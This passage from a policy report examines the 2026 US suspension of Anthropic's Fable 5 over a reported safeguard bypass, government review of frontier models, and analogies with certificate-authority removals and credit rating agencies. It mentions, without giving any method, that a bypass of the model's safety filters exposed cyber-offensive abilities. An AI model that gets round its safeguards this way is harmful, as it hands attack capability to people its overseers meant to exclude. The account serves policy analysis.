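David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said a "highly credible" partner of both sides had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable. On his account, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. In this version of events, Anthropic had put keeping its consumer product online ahead of safety.

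Anthropic described the fault as small and said it had little chance to discuss it. It said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. These accounts of whether officials warned Anthropic conflict less than they seem to, because officials may well have raised the problem in conversation, as Sacks says, without ever putting in writing what Anthropic had to fix.

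Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, who could have done the same things with Opus 4.8 while Fable was offline.

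Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it is the only public source for this. If this is accurate, one part of the department thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had led another part to act.

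The government can still defend a precautionary pause. Anthropic itself described the model behind Fable's filters as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 12 June nobody could rule out that a method which exposed minor abilities would expose serious ones with more work. This argument justifies restricting the model until the tests are finished, but it does not explain why officials kept their reasons from the company that had to run them.

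### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

On 26 June the government let a set of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, so the less restricted model came back first. Four days later Lutnick wrote in a letter that exporting either model "no longer required" a licence (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over Mythos access for its other American and foreign partners.

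By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users too.

Anthropic made four further promises when it announced the return:

- It would give government agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own staff working beside the evaluators.
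- It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic did not call these promises conditions of release. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Outsiders cannot tell from this which promises mattered or whether another developer would have to make the same ones. The third promise also creates a new dependence, because an agency that tests a company's models on computing power donated by that company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

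Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would not have prevented a dispute in June, but each side would have had to say which score it disagreed with.

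### Who chooses the first customers

OpenAI received no letter of its own, but its release of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it learned from the episode. The government requested a limited launch, which began on 26 June. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, and Quartz (2026) reported that the public rollout began the next day.

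In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from network defenders and others. It had agreed this time because it thought cooperation was the quickest way to a general release, and it wanted a repeatable procedure for later models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the two cases as an involuntary system of prior approval that the administration had labelled voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), arguing that the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer.

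The Center also called the export letter a stark contradiction of Trump's promise not to create a licensing system, but the two are legally compatible. The disclaimer in section 3(c) limits what officials may do under that section, and Commerce relied on separate export laws, which section 5(a) does not affect. The promise therefore protects developers less than it appears to, because officials can still require a licence under another authority.

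In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's security models. One source said the decisions would be made through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

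The White House (2026) officially describes Gold Eagle as a joint effort of the Treasury, the Pentagon and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to collect reports of vulnerabilities, check them, and coordinate repairs with industry. The launch announcement contains nothing about choosing who may use a model. Trump's order also covers the clearinghouse and the selection of trusted partners in separate sections.

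CNBC's sources may have conflated them, or officials may have done so in practice. Either way, the White House denied less than the report alleged. An official can truthfully deny approving releases while approving the list of people who get a model before its release, and the order openly provides for joint selection. It remains unknown whether a developer can add a customer the government objects to.

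### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary review framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went through it with invited companies and made clear they did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that outsiders could not tell whether allied governments might qualify as trusted partners.

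Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft and sent joint comments. The White House accepted their request that the government not interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares versions of a model during development. Three of the companies under review had therefore helped to write its rules. Regulators often consult an industry because its engineers know things that officials do not, but an open consultation would also have let smaller rivals and customers comment. Nolan (2026) found smaller laboratories unhappy about their exclusion. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that companies would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about.

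The framework also reportedly exempts open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). This spares small developers a burden and keeps the government out of the publication of software. But officials then review models that a developer could still withdraw and do not review open models, which nobody can recall after release.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a detailed public benchmark of offensive cyber skills would help attackers measure and improve their own systems. Attackers would gain nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which official decides, or how a developer can object. Five Democratic senators made that distinction in a letter of 3 August. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, covering the standards, the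 role of independent experts and any appeal. Stan reported that a coalition of groups from left and right also called for publication in September.

As an example of what secrecy would permit, the Center for American Progress says officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never learn of it. There is no evidence that anybody has tried this, but under the present arrangement outsiders could not tell if they had.

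### A gatekeeper that changes with each government

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department to test advanced models and develop guidance on their risks. In June 2025 Lutnick turned it into CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name, in line with the shift towards security that RUSI describes. Much of the daily work continued. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models for voluntary testing since 2024, and by May 2026 many other leading developers had agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

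As drift, the conversion is fairly mild. But a minister could change the institution's purpose without a vote in Congress.

Trump's June order then moved the central technical judgement, deciding which models count as covered, to the NSA director. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI. The NSA has deep knowledge of offensive hacking, and a civilian office would struggle to match its understanding of what foreign states can already do. But the NSA works in secret, by habit and by law, and it has a use for the flaws that these models find. Because it both defends networks and breaks into them, it may not rank a model's dangers as a hospital or a bank would.

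The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026. The designation restricted the military's use of Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to go to two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal designations.

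The courts reached opposite results on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims.

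Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law on sabotage-like risks covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that contractors can no longer be sure which conduct might get them blacklisted.

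Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. These facts make it easier to believe that a grudge motivated the June suspension. But Amazon's finding was real, a different department sent the letter, and officials restored both models within three weeks. Two weeks after the letter, they also asked OpenAI, which had a Pentagon contract and no such quarrel, to hold back its own model. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that another government might legitimately have done the same to Mythos. Because the government didn't publish an explanation, people had to judge the June decision by what they already thought of the officials who made it rather than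 on its merits.

The courts acted as a check on the Pentagon, but the first of these rulings took about six months. An 18-day suspension would end long before such a case did.

### Had Anthropic asked for this?

Some observers found Anthropic's objection ironic, because days before the letter its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a dangerous frontier model. Rozenshtein points out that Amodei supported this power only if an outside assessment first found the risks unacceptable and there were "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic repeated the point on the night of the shutdown, when it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

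So Anthropic had asked for the government to have this power, but not to use it this way. The distinction is fair, though it also serves the interests of a company that had just lost its best product. Anyone who urges a government to take powers over an industry should expect officials to use existing laws before Congress writes better ones. The James Madison Institute had warned of a related danger, that a choke point built with good intentions becomes a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. A statute with strict conditions would reduce that danger, and the proposed fixed expiry dates for emergency orders would reduce it further, but neither would eliminate it.

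The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. RUSI is more concerned with standards than with the choice of authority. It warns of fragmentation, as each developer and government sets its own terms of access, and of exclusion, as foreigners find that Washington can cut them off overnight. It also warns of capture. A company that the government has just blacklisted can hardly refuse "voluntary" requests, and another may welcome them because trusted-partner status helps it win contracts.

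RUSI's evidence for exclusion still consists mostly of plans. RUSI cites a European Commission package on technological sovereignty, a British industrial coalition that wants to build its own frontier model, and Singapore's decision to base its national programme on the Chinese open-weight model Qwen. Some of these began before June and have other causes. But the suspension would have given a government already unsure about relying on American models a good reason to keep an alternative.

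The European Union's AI Act shows that a government can demand access to models under published rules. Article 91 allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request. It can fine a company that refuses, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

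These powers are stronger than those in Trump's order because developers cannot decline to take part. They are also easier to check, because a company that receives a request can compare it with the Act. In practice, though, developers may show the AI Office less than they would show a friendly institute that cannot fine them. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it.

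### The position in December 2026

No export control now applies to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since released successors to both. The letter of 12 June set no formal precedent, but Commerce kept all of its authority when it withdrew the restriction and could send another such letter at any time.

Trump's order remains the basis of the review, and Congress has not replaced it with a statute. Conner found on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished, and that it was unclear which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have released it since. Anthropic remains under one of the Pentagon's two designations, and after the September ruling the company said it was considering a further appeal.

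## Web certificate authorities: removing a trusted intermediary without breaking the internet

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from all users because it could not separate foreign users from the rest. Browser makers once had a similar problem with certificate authorities, the companies and public bodies that vouch for the identity of websites. If a browser maker stopped trusting an authority, it broke every site that relied on that authority. Since 2011 browser makers have removed several authorities, including a very large one, and have gradually learned to do so with little harm to the sites.

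### Why any authority can endanger any site

When somebody opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank's server. The server holds a secret number, its private key, and hands out a matching public key. A certificate authority checks that the bank controls its web address, then signs a certificate, a short file that links the public key to that address. The browser checks the signature and confirms that the server holds the private key. The two can then encrypt their traffic.

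The browser comes with a list of accepted authorities, called a root store, which it uses to recognise the signature. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each maintain one, and an authority must be on all four to be of much use to its customers. Google accepted about 748 million valid certificates from 244 authorities in June 2024, according to *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store*, an analysis by the internet-scanning company Censys.

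By default, any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any address, so a bank cannot protect itself just by choosing a careful authority. An attacker who breaks into a different one, even in a country where the bank has no business, can make a certificate for the bank's address that browsers accept. The attacker must then redirect customers to a fake site, which is hard for an ordinary criminal but fairly easy for a government that controls internet providers.

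The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the minimum rules for issuing certificates. According to its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, these rules bind an authority only once browser makers adopt and enforce them.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch company that began as a venture of notaries, issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how an intruder entered the company's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and made the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates and could not rule out more.

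DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired a broken daily check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. It revoked the rogue certificates it could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of July believed it had contained the damage. The public learned of the break-in on 28 August, after a Gmail user in Iran posted that Chrome, which had an extra check for Google's own certificates, had refused a certificate for Google's site. Someone had been using a rogue certificate for weeks to impersonate Google to users at roughly 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. The number of people could be higher or lower.

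DigiNotar could not tell which of its certificates were genuine, because the intruder had tampered with its logs, which were kept on servers the intruder controlled. A rogue certificate could also carry the same serial number as a real one, so there was no sound basis for trusting any of them. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

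DigiNotar's customers included ministries, lawyers, notaries and court officers, and some needed more time. Its government certificates were not revoked until 28 September. The Dutch tax administration kept using some of them after 1 November, with additional security measures.

Users were exposed for 55 days, from the first rogue certificate to the general removal of DigiNotar from browsers' trust lists. DigiNotar knew about the break-in for 40 of those days before the public did. Once the evidence was public, browser makers removed DigiNotar in less than a week.

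### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

Symantec sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. On 19 January 2017, a post in a public Mozilla discussion group drew attention to some questionable Symantec certificates. Google's investigation raised the count of improperly issued certificates from 127 to 30,000, according to *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates* in Tom's Hardware.

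Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision and had known for some time that their security was poor. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) also cites an earlier incident in 2015 as part of a continuing pattern. CircleID (2017) reported that Symantec "strongly" objected to Google's action.

In its first plan, from March 2017, Google would have accepted Symantec certificates for shorter and shorter periods. The limit would have fallen from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64, according to Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017). After a long public debate, Google settled on a simpler timetable in July:

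- By 1 December 2017, another authority, DigiCert, would take over the issuing of Symantec's certificates on its own systems.
- In April 2018, Chrome 66 would refuse Symantec certificates issued before June 2016.
- In October 2018, Chrome 70 would refuse everything from Symantec's old systems, however recent, apart from a few independently run and audited branches.

Every affected site had to get a replacement certificate by one of these deadlines, from DigiCert or any other accepted authority. A site that bought another certificate from the old systems in autumn 2017 had to replace that one too within a year. When the first stage took effect, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) was still warning site owners that they would lose Chrome users if they didn't replace their certificates.

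Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it. Rowley (2025), in *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*, recalls that Mozilla barred Symantec's leadership from a role in the new operation and made DigiCert report publicly on the migration. Customers could therefore stay with the business they knew after the people who had run it badly lost control of it.

### Entrust, 2024

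In March 2024 a Google engineer reported that more than 20,000 certificates from Entrust, which supplied many banks, lacked a required field. Entrust answered that the omission harmed nobody and kept issuing certificates with the same fault. It declined to revoke the existing ones, saying that this would burden thousands of customers, many of whom replaced certificates by hand. Google's root programme (the team that manages its list of trusted authorities) criticised this response, and Entrust stopped issuing the faulty certificates within about ten hours. Three weeks later it had revoked only about half of them, as Censys recounts.

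Mozilla (2024) considered the original faults fairly minor and objected mainly to how Entrust had handled them. After similar incidents in 2020, Entrust had promised to revoke certificates on time and help customers automate replacing them. People in Mozilla's public discussion pointed out that Entrust had instead charged extra for automation.

There was good reason to expel Entrust over a missing field, though it may seem harsh. An authority has to meet the same kind of deadline when a thief steals a site's private key, and Entrust had shown for four years that it would put its customers' convenience first.

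Google announced on 27 June that Chrome would refuse new Entrust certificates, and later set the cut-off at 11 November. Mozilla asked Entrust for a recovery plan, and decided on 31 July that Firefox would refuse Entrust certificates issued after 30 November. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, explained that Entrust's new promises were much like the ones it had broken.

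Entrust had 571,469 valid certificates, less than 0.1% of those Chrome accepted. But Censys found its certificates on 876,681 machines, more than a quarter of them in financial services. Entrust first arranged to vet applicants for SSL.com, which issued the certificates and was responsible for any mistakes. In January 2025 it sold its customer contracts to Sectigo, another authority, and continued as a reseller. Sectigo did not buy Entrust's staff, systems or roots (the master certificates on browsers' lists).

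### Refusing new certificates first

| Authority | Evidence became public | Browsers began refusing certificates | Last old certificates stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | August 2011 | By early September 2011 | About the same time |
| Symantec | January 2017 | April 2018 | October 2018 |
| Entrust | March 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 to January 2026 |

If browser makers had dropped Symantec as quickly as they dropped DigiNotar, people would have seen security warnings on many honest sites, and some would probably have learned to click through them. The 2017 timetable gave sites time to move but still forced them to replace working certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes a gentler method for Entrust. Chrome refused only certificates dated after the cut-off, so a site could keep its old one until it expired and then buy the next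 one elsewhere. Entrust lost new business at once, while its customers had up to 398 days to switch, the maximum life of a certificate at the time.

This removes much of the problem of entrenchment. If old approvals stay valid for a limited time, an accreditation body can remove even a dominant evaluator immediately, and its customers can move to other evaluators later. Those evaluators need enough capacity to take them on.

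A staged removal also leaves the authority's old certificates in use, so it is unsuitable after a break-in. If DigiNotar had been removed this way, the intruder's certificates would have kept working. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, argues that a cut-off date provides almost no security, because an authority can write an earlier date on a new certificate. In a proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes, the CA/Browser Forum (2019) recorded that authorities had backdated certificates several times to get round such rules. Firefox used the date written by the authority, whereas Chrome used a timestamp from an outside log, which is much harder to fake.

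Ayer also found that much software that copies Mozilla's list, such as programs on Linux servers, ignored the cut-off date or misapplied it. Most of these programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, but a few would reject old ones too early. He advised operators of mail servers and similar services to replace their Entrust certificates before the deadline, even though browsers would still accept the existing ones.

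### How Certificate Transparency works

DigiNotar's records were worthless because the intruder could rewrite them. Certificate Transparency puts the record in public logs outside the authority. The project's website, Certificate Transparency, describes how a certificate gets into a log:

1. The authority prepares a precertificate, which contains everything in the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
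2. It sends the precertificate to one or more logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. On a Let's Encrypt log that Censys examined, the period was 24 hours.
4. The authority usually puts the timestamps into the final certificate, where browsers can check them.
5. The log adds the entry to its public record, which anyone can read.

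The log issues a promise first because a proof would take too long. Educated Guesswork explains that a log has to collect a batch of certificates before it can prove that one of them is in the record. With one batch a day, a new site would wait half a day on average.

The record is a Merkle tree, built with a hash function H that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. *Certificate Transparency* (2026), a blog post, gives an example with four certificates, c1 to c4, for a company's main site, programming interface, shop and mail server. The log first hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs:

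h1 = H(c1), h2 = H(c2), h3 = H(c3), h4 = H(c4)

a = H(h1, h2) and b = H(h3, h4)

root = H(a, b)

The log operator signs the root and publishes it. A change to any certificate changes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the tree. To prove that the shop's certificate c3 is there, the log supplies only h4 and a. The checker computes h3 from the certificate, combines it with h4 to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the tree, from about 20 hashes for a million certificates to about 30 for a billion.

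A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose four more certificates arrive the next day and their combined hash is d. The new root should be H(old root, d). An auditor who saved the old root needs only d to check this. If the operator had deleted or altered c2 overnight, H(old root, d) would not match the new root.

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to the public and the other to a victim. To catch this, auditors have to compare the signed roots that different people receive. An operator might also issue a timestamp for a certificate and never add the certificate to the log. Laurie points out in a draft of the technical standard that anyone holding the timestamp can demand an inclusion proof, and that a log's failure to produce one is evidence against it. These checks happen afterwards, so they do not slow the connection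 to the site.

### What logging catches and what it misses

Independent monitors read the logs and alert the owners of web addresses to new certificates. This works well because owners know which certificates they ordered. If browsers had required log timestamps in 2011, the person attacking Gmail users would have had to either publish the rogue Google certificate in a log, where Google could have found it within a day or so, or use a certificate that browsers would refuse.

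But a transparency log accepts false certificates as well as genuine ones, so somebody has to check it for the false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare, without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone abused them. Cloudflare runs transparency logs itself, yet it missed the certificates for about a year and a half. According to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Cloudflare admitted, "We failed three times." Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and its filters were inadequate.

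Logging also cannot reveal that someone has stolen a site's private key, because the certificate in the log is genuine. After such a theft, somebody has to cancel the certificate.

### Why cancelling certificates worked poorly

An authority can publish a revocation list with the serial numbers of cancelled certificates, or run a service that tells a browser whether one certificate is still good. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains why neither protected people well. A single web page may load material from dozens of addresses and so require dozens of queries. The answers can be slow, wrong or missing, and the queries can reveal to an outside company which sites a person visits.

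When a browser asks a certificate authority whether a site's certificate has been revoked and gets no answer, it must either block the page or load it anyway. If it blocks the page, a fault at one authority can make thousands of sites unreachable. If it loads the page, an attacker who controls the connection can use a revoked certificate by blocking the query.

Revocation also depends on the authority that made the mistake. DigiNotar could not revoke rogue certificates it did not know about, so on 1 September 2011 investigators had to change its certificate-checking service to approve only known good certificates and reject everything else. Entrust knew which certificates to revoke but delayed doing so. The CA/Browser Forum made these checking services optional from March 2024 but kept revocation lists compulsory.

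### Shorter certificates

To enforce an expiry date, a browser needs only a clock. In 2012 the Forum's rules allowed certificates to last five years. The limit has since fallen several times, and the current schedule runs to 2029. As with periodic examinations that catch every failure, the average exposure is half the interval, here the certificate's maximum life:

| Certificates issued | Maximum life | Average exposure without revocation |
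|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

An authority must also check more often that the customer still controls the address. By 2029, it will be allowed to reuse a check for only ten days. Without this limit, a former owner of an address could keep renewing the certificate using an old check.

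Short certificate lifetimes make a dishonest authority quicker to remove. Entrust's old certificates took up to 13 months to expire, but under the 2029 limit they would take less than seven weeks. Short lifetimes do not stop a dishonest authority from issuing a new false certificate whenever an old one expires.

Shorter certificate lifetimes require sites to automate renewal. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has issued 90-day certificates since 2015, partly to encourage this. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it now also offers six-day certificates and will lower its maximum to 45 days by February 2028. Very short lifetimes also make sites depend more on their authority staying in operation. A site with a six-day certificate goes down if its authority stops working for a week and the site has not arranged a substitute.

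Browser makers also set time limits on the authorities' own keys. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* explains that Firefox stops accepting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. An authority that wants to continue has to get a newer root accepted.

### Removals in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would refuse new certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives nearly the same reasons Google gave for removing Entrust, including repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google acted even though some of Chunghwa Telecom's certificates named Taiwan's cabinet as the issuing organisation. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a post on the practitioner blog Unmitigated Risk, treats the announcement as another instance of a recurring failure.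 Entrust's removal may have led other authorities to behave better, but it was not enough to make these two comply.

Firmaprofesional (2026) lost its place in Chrome's list of trusted authorities because of how its certificates were structured. On 10 July 2026, Google told the company that certificates under its root broke a rule requiring a separate hierarchy for websites, and set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional did not ask for an exemption and said it would request removal from the other browsers too. Such rules also apply to authorities in good standing. DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* that Chrome would remove three of its roots on 1 July 2026 for a similar reason, but would accept older certificates until they expired.

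### The power of the browser makers

Browser makers carried out these removals, and no comparable body can remove a browser maker. Trust in more than two hundred authorities has partly become trust in four organisations. In terms of threshold approval, admitting an authority takes all four and removing it takes only one, because a single refusal can ruin its business. This arrangement suits people who worry more about bad authorities than about unfair removals.

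Google's test is whether an authority brings Chrome users more value than risk, which leaves a lot to Google's judgement. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it can remove competitors. The browser makers also influence the rules. The Forum did not adopt a 2019 proposal to limit certificates to about a year, and Apple imposed that limit itself in 2020. When Apple proposed a 47-day limit in 2025, all four browser makers and 25 authorities voted in favour. Five authorities abstained, including Entrust, and none voted against. The authorities may have been persuaded or may have concluded that resistance was pointless.

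Defenders of the system can reply that the root programmes decide separately and publish their reasons. In Entrust's case, Mozilla listed the incidents, asked for a reply, invited comments and decided a month after Google, with a different cutoff date. According to DigiCert, Apple also stopped trusting Entrust certificates for email and timestamping. Removal from one list does not mean removal from the others, and CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) shows that Chunghwa Telecom was still voting in the Forum as an issuer in July 2026. An employer that disagrees with Google can also set Chrome to accept an authority on its own computers.

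Publication is the stronger part of this reply. Anyone can read what Entrust did and judge whether it deserved removal. The public could not judge the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic until Bloomberg published it. The programmes' independence is the weaker part, because few businesses will buy a certificate that Chrome rejects, so Google's decision largely settled the matter before Mozilla announced its own. Separate decisions can also leave some users unprotected. Microsoft's systems accepted Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 by default, although Chrome, Firefox and Apple's systems did not.

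### What AI access lacks

A site with automated software can get an equivalent certificate from another authority in minutes, without its visitors noticing. Mistakenly removing an authority therefore does little harm, which makes it easier to accept four organisations having so much power. But a hospital that loses access to a frontier model may not find an equivalent. Extending existing permissions for a while would help it prepare, but would not create another supplier.

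Errors are also harder to recognise in AI permits than in web certificates. Google can immediately spot a certificate for its own address that it never ordered. Some researchers propose transparency logs for AI permits, but an outsider who read the entry "this company may use the model for security research" could not tell from it whether the company deserved the permit.

Browsers check certificates whenever they open a secure connection, so a change to the list of trusted authorities soon takes effect almost everywhere. No such check happens when somebody runs a downloaded model on their own computer. A rogue certificate also becomes useless once browsers refuse it, but an attack program built with a frontier model still works after the model's developer closes the user's account.

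## Credit rating agencies and auditors: checkers paid by those they check

A website can replace its certificate authority within minutes, but a company that borrows by selling bonds cannot replace its credit rating agency so easily. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and three of them, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, have dominated the business for half a century. They kept that position through two large failures, one in 2001 and one that helped to cause the financial crisis of 2008. Borrowers pay the agencies that grade them, just as companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. AI developers have a similar arrangement with private testing companies such as Irregular.

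### How ratings became part of the law

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, who could cancel their subscriptions if the ratings proved poor. Around 1970 they began to charge the bond issuers instead. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share one subscriber's copy, and the sudden bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970 made investors want more proof that issuers were sound. The change let everybody read ratings for free, but it also made the agencies' customers the parties that wanted high grades.

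The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to hold capital against possible losses on their investments. In 1975 it let them hold less against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified because people across the country already used them. The SEC never defined the term or explained how another agency could earn it. It recognised four more agencies by 2000, but all four disappeared in mergers.

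This made it hard for new agencies to enter the market, because an agency had to be widely used to win recognition, and investors had little use for ratings that regulators did not recognise. Other regulators then copied the SEC's term into their own rules for banks, insurers and investment funds.

The same rules made a recognised agency hard to remove. Suppose a pension fund may hold only bonds that a recognised agency has rated "investment grade", meaning a fairly low risk of default. If the SEC strikes off the agency, the fund must sell any bond that no other agency has rated. Every other fund under the same rule must sell at the same time, so prices fall even though the borrowers are as sound as before. The SEC would therefore have hesitated to remove a large agency, however badly it performed.

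### Enron and the mortgage securities

The energy company Enron hid much of its debt in partnerships outside its published accounts. All three agencies rated its bonds investment grade until 28 November 2001, four days before it filed for bankruptcy, although its share price had been collapsing for weeks. The agencies had some excuse, because Enron had misled them and a downgrade would have let some lenders demand early repayment, which could itself have bankrupted the company.

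None of the three lost its recognition. Congress told the SEC to write a report on rating agencies but did not reform the industry until 2006, when the second failure was already well under way. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of that year gave new agencies a formal way to register.

Banks were bundling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layers took the first losses, so the agencies gave the top layers their highest grade, triple-A. A handful of Wall Street banks put together most of these mortgage securities, so each bank mattered more to an agency than an ordinary company, which is one of thousands of customers paying for ratings. Each bank could also take its next deal to whichever agency was most generous.

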